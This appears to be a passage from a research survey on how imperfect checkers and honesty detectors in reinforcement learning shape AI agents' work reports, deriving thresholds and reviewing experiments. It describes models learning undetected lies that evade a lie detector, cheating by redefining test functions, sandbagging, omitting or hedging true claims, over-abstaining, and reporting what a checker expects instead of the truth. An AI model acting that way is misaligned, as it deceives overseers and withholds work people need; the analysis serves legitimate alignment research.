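In an extreme version, the researchers had the grader reject every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the text. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the formula rules. A model does not recover if it can't find a form the grader accepts, and it has nothing to learn from in a subject area where the grader rejects everything.

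Accepting wrong answers did far more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote imitation Python code with an invented output, and their arithmetic collapsed. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models mostly still reasoned correctly, but they could earn full reward without a correct answer and stopped improving. The average error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In a related test, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting them on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at first but a worse final result.

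Ordinary graders also harm training when they reject correct answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with a rule-based mathematics grader scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second model accepted some of the correct answers that the rules had rejected.

A grader's error rates can also change as the model improves, even without a deliberate fault. The survey cites a grader without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest. The share of incorrect answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. These tests were done outside reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a J measured before training may have changed by the end.

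### From answers to reports

All these training experiments score answers to fixed problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a model while examining errors in verifying agents' work. Unlike an answer, a report contains several claims, and the agent decides which ones to make.

An agent under a mismatch penalty can avoid the check on a claim by leaving the claim out, but none of these mathematics and coding experiments gave a model a way to avoid being checked. With a correct grader, a model that gives no answer in these tasks earns no more than it would for a wrong one. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues it earned less, because a response without a code block got −0.25 and a program that failed to run got 0. Egashira and colleagues' models could change the language or format of an answer, but they still had to submit one for grading.

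## When vagueness or silence pays better than an accurate claim

The date-parser agent has restarted the service, queried it and received a healthy response. It can report that the service is healthy or leave the service out of its report. The reward function and the checker's error rates determine which option scores higher.

### When a true claim costs more than it earns

Suppose a claim earns a reward of $b$ if it passes the check and costs λ if the checker judges it a mismatch, while leaving it out earns 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true, given what the agent has observed. The rule below is a derivation from these assumptions, not an experimental finding. The claim passes with probability

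$$P = q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\delta) = 1 - \delta + q(\delta - \alpha)$$

Its average reward is $bP - \lambda(1-P)$. If δ is greater than α, this is above zero only when

$$q > \frac{\delta - t}{\delta - \alpha}, \qquad t = \frac{b}{b+\lambda}$$

With $b = 1$ and λ = 9, $t$ is 0.1, so under a perfect checker the claim is worth making if it is more than 90% likely to be true. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 94%. Missed errors alone would lower it to 89%, because a false claim sometimes passes, but false mismatches raise it by more.

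A claim that is certainly true scores $b - (b+\lambda)\alpha$ on average, which is negative whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $t$. So once $\alpha$ is above 0.10, making even a certainly true claim lowers the agent's expected score, and a better detection rate does not change this.

| λ, with b = 1 | Threshold for q, perfect checker | Threshold for q, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9 | Highest α at which a certain truth breaks even |
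|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.99 | No claim is worth making | 0.01 |

A trainer who raises λ to discourage false claims therefore needs a checker with a lower α. FaithDetector's measured α of about 2% would allow a λ of up to 44 times $b$. The 19% estimated earlier for a rerun of 212 independent tests would allow only about four times $b$.

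The reward formula at the start, the task reward minus λ for each mismatch, has $b = 0$, so a claim can only lose reward. Even with a perfect checker, silence is the better choice unless the agent is certain its claim is true. With any α above zero, silence is better even then. For a claim that is 99% likely to be true, the average loss is 0.01λ with a perfect checker and about 0.06λ, nearly six times as much, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9.

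For a perfect checker, the threshold is the same as the one that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes for benchmark questions. Kalai and colleagues would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, since a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. They are concerned about guessing rather than silence. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so λ is zero and a wrong guess loses no points. They prove that "I don't know" is never the best response under such grading, which nine of the ten benchmarks they list use, including SWE-bench.

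Their threshold assumes that the grader recognizes correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader requiring an exact match can reject a valid answer that is missing from its list. A model trained against such a grader could learn to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

### Why a positive J is no longer enough

An accurate claim still earns more than an inaccurate one whenever J is above zero. With $b = 1$, λ = 9, α = 0.12 and δ = 0.9, an accurate claim earns −0.2 on average and an inaccurate one earns −8. But silence earns 0, so the agent does best by making neither claim, and it learns to withhold true statements as well as false ones.

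The linear result assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for every output. Silence breaks this assumption because the checker can't wrongly reject a claim the agent never made. Cai and colleagues note that when error rates vary with the output, their formulas correct the average error but do not remove all the bias.

Economists have studied a similar problem in law. If courts sometimes punish people who drove carefully, a careful driver can reduce the risk by driving less. Ivan Png analyzed courts that err in both directions in a 1986 paper. Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, summarize his result as showing that getting people to act in the socially best way takes a subsidy as well as a penalty. The subsidy plays the same role as $b$ by making a lawful activity worthwhile despite occasional wrongful penalties. In the standard theory, convicting an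 innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, just as α and δ count equally in J. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two errors no longer have equal effects when people are risk-averse. For an agent that can stay silent, the effects are unequal even without risk aversion, because α alone determines whether a truth it is certain of is worth stating.

### What an agent could learn to do

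**Omission.** Suppose again that $b = 1$ and λ = 9, and that the agent is certain of all four claims in the date-parser report. The 1% in the first row is illustrative. The other values come from the earlier examples, in which the trainer closes the sandbox before the health query and the checker counts a rewritten lock file as a configuration change.

| Accurate claim | α | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
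| The agent edited the parser | 1% | +0.9 |
| All 212 tests passed | 19% | −0.9 |
| The restarted service is healthy | 100% | −9 |
| No configuration file changed | 100% | −9 |

The full report earns −18, while a report that mentions only the edit earns +0.9. The shorter report is accurate and will almost always pass, but it leaves out most of what the developer needs to know. Agents can also leave out failures for the same reason. If one test failed because it is flaky, a rerun has an 81% chance of contradicting the agent's accurate report of the failure, so reporting it earns −7.1.

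**Hedging.** The agent could also write "the tests appear to pass", which a checker can hardly contradict. Suppose such a sentence earns $h$ and never draws a mismatch. The specific claim is then better only if

$$\alpha < \frac{b-h}{b+\lambda}$$

If the vague sentence gets half credit ($h = 0.5$), the highest tolerable α falls from 10% to 5%. With full credit, any α above zero favors the vague sentence.

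Some qualifications make a claim more specific rather than vaguer. "All 212 tests passed in my run, before I restarted the service" is more specific than the original claim. If the checker takes the qualification into account, it will read the log of that run instead of rerunning the suite, and the penalty will have improved the report. But the agent has no reason to include the qualification if the checker ignores it.

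**Shorter reports.** Experiments provide evidence that models respond by reporting less, though the evidence comes from question answering. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to write long answers. A judge model split each answer into claims and compared them with reference documents. The main part of the reward was 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise. An answer with no extra detail lost only 0.2, so a model risked little by dropping a doubtful claim.

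The claim counts below are from the training version that scored only the final answer. Multiplying each count by the share of claims that were correct gives the number of correct claims per answer.

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer, before and after training | Correct claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
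| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |

The remaining claims were more often correct, but the models also left out many correct ones. The trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FactScore questions, which explains part of its decline there. However, when the judge received a summary of the model's reasoning, Qwen3-4B's correct claims on FactScore rose from 4.8 to 6.1.

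Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judge rejected correct claims, and even a perfect judge would have rewarded the models for dropping doubtful claims. So the experiment can't separate the effect of false mismatches from that of the all-or-nothing reward. In another version, the judge checked every step of the model's reasoning, and scores on LongFact fell. Wang and colleagues suspect false mismatches there, because the judge may have treated tentative steps, which the model later corrected, as final claims. If a checker makes this mistake with work reports, agents could learn not to mention errors they found and fixed.

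A mismatch penalty can also make an agent check its work more carefully. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, a claim that is 80% likely to be true is not worth making. If one more test raises that to 99%, the claim earns +0.4 on average, compared with +0.9 under a perfect checker, so false mismatches cut the reward for verification by more than half. Once α is above 10%, the claim is not worth stating however much the agent tests it, so this part of the reward gives the agent no reason to test.

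Some kinds of verification reduce α itself. An agent that runs the suite five times may find the flaky test before the checker does, and one that waits for the service to stabilize avoids some races. Neither helps if the trainer always closes the sandbox first.

**Blaming flakiness.** Trainers who know about flaky tests may excuse a failure that the agent describes as flaky. The agent could then learn to write "one test failed, but it is flaky" about any failure. A checker might accept the explanation after a single passing rerun. But if the agent's edit introduced a race condition that makes the test fail half the time, the rerun will still pass half the time. I predict this behavior from the incentives, and the experiments described here do not test it.

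An agent may correctly determine that the service is healthy and that the checker will report it as down. If it has to report one or the other, it gets a higher reward for matching the checker and reporting that the service is down.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. An agent that instead gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable is an "evaluation simulator". They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn how those mistakes arise, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible average reward under every change to its environment. Current models do not meet this strong condition, so the theorem describes what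 the reward favors and does not predict what a particular training run will produce.

Whether an agent can learn to predict a checker's mistake depends on the cause. An agent can't predict that a particular test will fail at random, so the truth remains its best guess at what the test will show. But it can learn that a checker reads an outdated copy of a database. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reports the weather from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the evaluator uses a different station, the agent does best by ignoring the gauge. If the evaluator read the same jammed gauge, the agent would do best by reporting no wind, even if it knew the wind was blowing.

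Removing every mistake from training does not fully solve the problem. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set as working or broken. An agent can get perfect reward by learning which code works or by learning what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only after training, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can't rule out the second policy, the evaluation simulator, if it selects only for capability and the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training data. This second theorem shows only that training could produce a dishonest policy, whereas learnable mistakes during training give the dishonest policy the highest reward.

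### Whether training would produce silence

The comparisons so far use average rewards, but an agent will learn to stay silent only if silence loses little reward and the agent tries it at least occasionally. To drop only the claims that the checker often rejects, the agent must also be able to recognize them.

If leaving a claim out costs $s$, the threshold formula stays the same except that $t$ becomes

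$$t = \frac{b+s}{b+\lambda}$$

When $s$ equals λ, $t$ is 1 and silence never scores better than an accurate claim. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in question answering from −1 to 0 across separate training runs, with +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. At −1, the models answered nearly every question, but at −0.9 they answered far fewer.

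By the formula, a model that receives a reward of −0.9 for abstaining should abstain only when it is less than 5% likely to be right. At a reward of 0, the threshold should be 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives. The share of questions answered should therefore have fallen gradually as the reward rose from −0.9 to 0, but it stayed within a narrow range after the first drop. This preliminary study suggests that penalizing abstention slightly less than a wrong answer can have a large effect, and that trainers can't rely on the size of the reward to produce a chosen abstention rate.

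Training can also reinforce silence only if it occurs. If an agent leaves out a particular claim in 1% of its reports, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing at least one omission, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Reports vary in what they mention, so omissions are probably common enough for training to reinforce. Models learned to refuse easily in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. One model's rate of wrong answers dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed until later.

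When the error is systematic, an agent can easily recognize risky claims because it only needs to associate statements about service health with low reward. With random errors, it might learn that claims about tests are riskier than claims about edits, but not which test will fail next. Some evidence suggests that models can act on their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%, even without being given a threshold. When given one, the model followed it imperfectly and gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the proper weight. These results concern confidence in an answer, whereas an agent avoiding false mismatches has to estimate how the checker will respond.

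#### GRPO can favor the claim anyway

In small groups, GRPO can favor accurate claims even when silence has a higher average reward. Suppose eight attempts have the same task reward, but seven make a true claim and one omits it, with $b = 1$, λ = 9 and α = 0.12. The average reward is 0 for silence and −0.2 for the claim. But with 41% probability, the checker rejects none of the seven claims, and the silent attempt has the lowest reward in the group and gets an advantage of −2.65. If the checker rejects one claim, the penalty of 9 greatly increases the standard deviation, so the silent attempt's advantage is only +0.11. Averaged over all cases, its advantage is about −0.95, so training makes omission less likely.

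In a group of 64 with one silent attempt, at least one false mismatch is almost certain, and silence has an average advantage of about +0.04. The protection also disappears at any group size when $b = 0$. The silent attempt then gets a positive advantage if the checker rejects any claim, and if it rejects none, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a related effect in GRPO. When at most one attempt in a group gives an answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, and GRPO favors answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Applied to reports, this means training could revive a claim that has become rare, if the claim passes more than half of its checks and is rewarded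 when it passes.

#### Silence can spread to good claims

A perfectly rational agent would leave out only the claims that lose reward. In the same paper, Che and colleagues show that a model that learns in small steps can end up refusing nearly everything, including questions it can answer. This can happen when answering everything loses reward on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the model's decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters. Losses on questions it should skip then also make it less willing to answer the ones it should attempt.

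False mismatches can create the first condition. Suppose 92% of an agent's claims are accurate, with $b = 1$ and λ = 9. If the agent makes every claim, it averages +0.2 per claim under a perfect checker, but −0.18 under a checker with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9.

A KL penalty offers little protection. If the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function, the combined effect of reward and penalty on $v$ is

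$$\sigma'(v)\,[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,]$$

Here $m$ is the average reward for answering, β is the strength of the KL penalty and $v_0$ is the original value of $v$. The factor $\sigma'(v)$ approaches zero as answers become rare, so the reward signal and the KL penalty's pull toward the original behavior both vanish. The overall average reward rises toward zero because the model answers, and loses reward, less often. A trainer looking only at the reward would think the model was improving.

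In tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to answer again. The proofs cover simplified models, and some of their assumptions don't hold for an ordinary language model, so these tests are the better evidence that the effect can occur in practice.

### Required fields and rewards for completeness

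A trainer can remove the incentive for silence by requiring a form with fixed fields, such as the number of tests passed, the state of the service and whether any configuration file changed, and penalizing a blank field at least as much as a mismatch. For a yes-or-no field whose answer the agent knows, a true answer then gets more reward on average than a false one whenever J is above zero, so the linear result applies again. False mismatches still reduce the agent's reward, but it can't avoid that loss by saying less.

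The form does not help where J is negative. An agent that must report the state of the service, and knows that the checker will find it down, scores higher by writing "down", even if the service is up at the time of the report. Requiring an answer can therefore turn an omission into a false statement, and it forces an agent that never queried the service to guess. Allowing "unknown" removes that pressure, but if "unknown" carries no penalty, an agent can use it to withhold what it knows.

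A trainer can instead reward longer or more detailed reports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested this for long answers. A model trained with a reward for accuracy and relevance gave 23% more detail than the original model, and its precision, the share of claims that were correct, rose by 23.1 points. Its answers beat the original model's in 54.4% of direct comparisons. A model trained with a large bonus for detail made 88% more factual claims and gained 22 points of precision, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons. It had started adding true but less relevant facts.

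*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same problem in another reward based on the number of supported claims. Adding true statements that did not address the question raised the reward. About two fifths of the long answers contained such filler, regardless of which method had trained the model to write at length.

An agent could fill a work report in the same way, by listing every file it opened and every command it ran. These claims are easy to verify, so their α is low and each earns nearly the full $b$. Including the claim about the service would still lose reward, so the agent would leave it out. A bonus for the number of claims therefore doesn't bring back claims that the checker often rejects, but a required field or a bonus for that particular claim can.

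Che and colleagues propose a different kind of required field. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and the developer hides low-confidence answers only after training. The confidence earns

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score, and a model maximizes it on average by stating the true probability. In their experiments, this training increased the number of questions answered, accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence.

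For work reports, $Y$ would be the checker's verdict, so the best $c$ is the probability that the claim passes, which is $P$ in the formula above. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, an agent scores best by stating 95% for a claim it is certain is true and 10% for one it is certain is false. If the errors are random and the trainer knows both rates, the trainer can convert these figures back into the probability that the claim is true. The conversion fails if there is a systematic error that the trainer hasn't noticed. An agent that is certain the service is healthy would state a confidence of 0, because the checker always rejects that claim.

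## Training experiments with imperfect honesty detectors

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether false mismatches teach agents to hedge or stay silent. Such a test would vary α while agents learn to report their work, then count what their reports contain. Gupta and Joshi's survey found no such test, and in November 2026 Yang and colleagues wrote that the effect of training on claim-by-claim feedback had not yet been tested.

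The available evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have trained models against fallible lie detectors, cheating monitors and judges of honesty, and have rewarded models for saying "I don't know". These experiments differ in which kind of error they varied and in whether the model could answer vaguely or decline to answer.

### When the detector misses lies

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a prompt gives a model some facts and a user then asks about them. In one, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one says the system has worked normally.

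The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study. A truthful response scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. An undetected lie scored 2, to represent raters who prefer lies they don't recognize. Cundy and Gleave used these scores to simulate raters' choices, trained a reward model on those choices, and then trained Llama against the reward model with GRPO.

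If the detector caught a fixed share δ of lies however the model worded them, a lie would score on average

$$2(1-\delta) - \delta = 2 - 3\delta$$

which is less than the truth scores once δ exceeds one third. But after training with a detection rate of 57%, the model lied in 93% of its responses. With a rate of 95%, it lied in 8%. The formula is only a rough guide, because the model learned from the reward model's estimates and not from the scores themselves. Still, the trained models' lies nearly always evaded the detector used in training. GRPO had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so the detection rate measured beforehand no longer applied.

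Two changes made the models more honest. One was training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so the model gets no feedback on which of its own lies succeed. The other was a strong KL penalty under GRPO. With δ near 70%, about 90% of responses were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and deception approached zero as the penalty grew.

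Of the detector's errors, only missed lies affected the scores in this experiment. Moving the detector's threshold also changed the false alarm rate, but in the procedure that Cundy and Gleave simulated, a careful reviewer examines every flagged response, so a truthful response scores 1 even after a false alarm. If a false alarm had instead lowered the score to −1, a truthful response would have averaged 1 − 2α. At α = 1%, which corresponded to a δ of about 91%, that average is 0.98. A loss that small would have been a weak test of whether false alarms discourage truthful responses.

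The experiment did not measure hedging either. Cundy and Gleave counted a response as deceptive if it directly contradicted the facts in the prompt, so a vague but true response counted the same as a complete one. Cautious wording appeared at a very weak KL penalty, where every response opened with a label about responding with caution, followed by "Initial reports suggest". But most responses at such weak penalties were undetected lies, so the caution mainly accompanied false statements rather than replacing risky true ones.

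A checker that reads system state should be harder to evade, since rewording a false claim does not change a log file. It is weakest where a language model interprets the claim or the evidence. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate tool outputs began adding assurances of success to them. Its scores from a judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

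### When false alarms count as well

In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to solve programming problems and left a loophole in the grader that let the model redefine the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat this way and did so on about 79% of held-out problems. The researchers then added monitors to flag cheating and compared two ways of using the flags. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The other, called screening, left flagged attempts out of the training update.

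To study the effect of monitor errors, one experiment reversed some of the labels from a monitor that was always right, lowering its accuracy to 90% or 70%. If the reversals affected honest and cheating attempts equally, the 90% monitor flagged 10% of honest attempts (α) and 90% of cheating attempts (δ), while the 70% monitor flagged 30% and 70%. False alarms and missed cheating increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

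With a perfect monitor, both methods nearly eliminated cheating. With the 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A monitor that read the model's activations was right only 80% of the time, but combined with a penalty it kept cheating at zero. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of whether cheating would spread.

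The monitors' accuracy did predict how well the models learned to program. One monitor, a language model judge, was right only about half the time during training. It caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms. With a penalty, it still gave some protection against cheating, but the model learned much less programming than with a better monitor.

At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because a wrongful penalty pushes the model away from good code, while screening only wastes the attempt. However, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

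That penalty run shows why λ is hard to choose when a monitor misses some cheating and flags some honest code. A cheating attempt received a reward of 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, for an average of 0.8. An honest but wrong solution received 0.5, less than the average for cheating. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1, but each false alarm would also have taken more reward away from honest code.

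The model had to submit a program and wrote no report, so it had no claims to leave out. The text around the code changed in two runs where cheating spread. In one, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was less accurate. In the other, a language model compared responses from the start and end of training and found that the later ones had more code comments that expressed uncertainty or misdescribed the code. These changes do not show that the model was avoiding false alarms, because single runs are weak evidence and the changes probably helped to hide cheating.

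### When the model must give an account of itself

OpenAI's confession training is closer to work reporting. After answering a request, the model writes a separate confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

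Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty earns the most reward if the judge accepts an honest confession more often than a dishonest one. This is the condition J > 0 again. It is enough here because the model can't skip the confession, just as an agent can't skip a required field, though the model can still leave an instruction off the list.

One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge rewarded the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think this is because an honest admission shows the judge where to look. Confession accuracy was also high when the model had followed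 the instructions. The researchers tracked accuracy during training but did not vary the judge's error rates.

A judge can easily verify an admission about word counts because the text doesn't change before the check. Some admissions in a work report are harder to verify, such as one that a flaky test failed, because the result may change before the judge checks it.

Barak and colleagues also measured something close to hedging and omission. A separate judge sorted confessions by whether the model admitted that misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective, mentioned the misbehavior elsewhere, said it was unsure, did not mention it, or denied it. Training with a fallible judge made full admissions more common and expressions of uncertainty less common when the model had misbehaved, but made little difference when it had not.

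The results varied between tests, and in one of them the model made full admissions less often after training. In that test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, the rules said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid the rule. Barak and colleagues do not report how often the confession judge was wrong in these tests, so the omissions can't be linked to false alarms.

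### When a safe answer always pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that could give a safe answer, much like the vague sentence that tests "appear to pass". The safe answer always earned a fixed reward, while a specific answer earned its reward only if a checker accepted the evidence. For example, a model could call a program correct, which was never checked, or call it buggy and supply an input that made it fail.

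Their basic prediction is that specific answers will survive training if the payoff ratio is above 1 and give way to the safe answer if it is below 1. This ratio is the average reward for a specific answer, at the model's initial pass rate, divided by the reward for the safe answer.

The ratio also applies to work reports. Adding λ to every reward turns silence into a safe answer worth λ and a passing claim into one worth $b + \lambda$. For a claim that is certainly true, the ratio is

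$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(b+\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

which is below 1 when α is greater than $b/(b+\lambda)$, the threshold derived in the previous section. The experiments therefore test the same comparison with real training, but the answers failed because the models made mistakes, not because the checker did.

#### Refusing to answer

In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on grade-school math problems and was initially right on 70% of those it answered. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. At the initial accuracy, the payoff ratio is 1 when λ is about 2.3, which means that answering and saying "I don't know" score the same on average. In two runs with λ near 9, the model answered at most 3% of held-out problems by the end. In one run with λ near 3, it kept answering.

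Refusing is the right choice at λ = 9 when the chance of success is below 90%, but a model that is right on 70% of problems overall can probably solve some of them more than 90% of the time. The model had most likely stopped giving many good answers. The grader in this case used reference answers and had no injected errors. If it rejected 10% of correct answers, the initial pass rate would fall from 70% to 63%, and a λ of about 1.7 would be enough to bring the ratio down to 1.

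Such over-abstention can be temporary. Bottman and Oblomkov describe earlier work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which over-abstention faded under one penalty but spread to every question under a harsher one. They also cite the KARL study, which found that a fixed reward scheme can make early over-abstention permanent.

#### Recovering through better work

To find out why some models recover, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles under two rewards. One used a real checker, and the other rewarded specific answers at random, at the model's initial pass rate, whether or not the evidence was valid.

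At a payoff ratio of 0.95, the model's rate of giving the specific answer when it was right fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with the real checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended with almost no specific answers. Under the real checker, the model had learned to give better evidence, which raised its pass rate from 77% to about 86% and brought the ratio above 1.

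The difference matters for false mismatches because an agent can't remove random ones by working more carefully. Even a claim that is certain to be true passes at most 1 − α of the time. An agent whose own mistakes make specific claims not worth making can recover by making fewer mistakes, but if the checker's random errors are enough to have that effect, the agent's situation is closer to that in the lottery runs.

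#### Effects on other answers

The safe answer was sometimes right, as when a program had no bug, and rewarding it in those cases also made the model give that answer when it was wrong. At a payoff ratio of 1.25, one code model identified only 26% of buggy programs after ten training steps. When trained without any correct programs, it identified 92% of buggy programs, but by step 30 it no longer labeled any correct program as correct.

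This suggests that an agent rewarded for writing "unknown" in work reports about services it never queried may start writing "unknown" about services it did query. This also supports Che and colleagues' finding that refusals can spread to questions a model can answer.

A very large reward for specific answers also caused errors. At a payoff ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training. Rewarding specific claims too heavily may therefore lead a model to make false ones.

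The models that stopped giving specific answers may still have had the information needed to give them. On the logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a classifier to the model's activations before training. The classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle in ten models that later collapsed into the safe answer, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

These models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and many settings had a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov also used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that the usual division would lower the threshold for one of their models, which would then keep giving specific answers whenever an accepted one gets a higher reward than the safe answer. This result points in the same direction as the earlier calculation that GRPO can favor claims in small groups.

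### Which predictions have support

| Predicted response | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| Omission | Models refused nearly every question under a high penalty, with no injected grading errors |
| Shorter reports | Wang and colleagues' models made fewer claims, but the effect of false alarms is unknown |
| Hedging | It decreased in confessions. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, cautious wording accompanied lies |
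| More careful work | Bottman and Oblomkov's model gave better evidence under a real checker |
| Blaming flaky tests | Not measured |
| Reporting the checker's expected result instead of the truth | Models learned to evade detectors, but nobody tested this on work reports |

In the recovered runs at a ratio of 0.95 (fourth row), specific answers passed 12 points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from better answers and only one from avoiding puzzles the model would have failed. The model had not become good at choosing when to give a specific answer. An agent with this weakness would omit good claims along with risky ones.

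None of these experiments both penalized the model when a detector raised a false alarm and let the model shorten its report. The monitors for cheating raised false alarms, but the model wrote no report. The math model could refuse to answer, but its training did not deliberately include false alarms. Confessions resemble reports, but nobody varied the judge's errors.

### An experiment that would answer the question

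The experiment could use coding tasks that end in a work report, with a checker that reads the logs and saved files from the agent's own run. Researchers would have to audit the tasks first, because existing tests can be unreliable. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks it judged have a test that rejects correct fixes. Flaws this common could hide the effect of a few percent of added errors.

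The researchers would start with a reliable checker, change some of its match verdicts on accurate claims to mismatches, and keep δ fixed. Suppose a passing claim earns $b = 1$, a mismatch subtracts λ = 9, and silence earns 0. A claim that the agent is certain of then earns the same on average as silence when α = 10%. The predictions below follow from these average rewards.

| Arm | Injected errors | Prediction |
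|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Specific claims survive |
| Random | 2%, 7% or 20% of accurate claims, whatever their type | Specific claims survive at 2% and 7% but disappear at 20% |
| One claim type | 70% of accurate claims about running services | Claims about services disappear and others survive, unless silence spreads |
| Unrelated penalty | Equal average losses on randomly chosen reports, whatever they claim | Learning slows, but omission brings no benefit |

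The lowest random rate is close to FaithDetector's measured α, and the highest is close to the estimate for rerunning 212 independent tests. If one claim in ten concerns a service, the third arm starts with the same average α as the 7% random arm, so the two differ only in whether the agent can predict the errors. The last arm separates the effect of noisy rewards from the incentive to avoid checks.

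A second version would give vague statements half credit. The break-even rate is then 5%, so at 7% the agent should switch from specific claims to vague ones. Both versions should use groups of 8 and 64 attempts, because GRPO may preserve specific claims in the smaller groups even when those claims lose reward on average.

The researchers would then test the agents on new tasks with no injected errors. For each task, they would list the facts a developer needs, such as which tests failed and whether the service was running. Without knowing which arm an agent came from, human raters would record whether its report states each fact specifically and accurately, states it vaguely, gets it wrong or leaves it out. The researchers would score the work separately to see whether the agent had also become worse at programming.

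Yang and colleagues propose a way to test such a scoring method in advance. Researchers keep the record of the work fixed and compare a faithful report with an overstated one and an overly hedged one. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. For example, the agent that wrongly listed a chart button among seven updated locations could correct its report faithfully by still listing the locations it updated and saying that the button is unfinished. If it withdrew the whole claim, it would avoid the error but hide the updates it did make.

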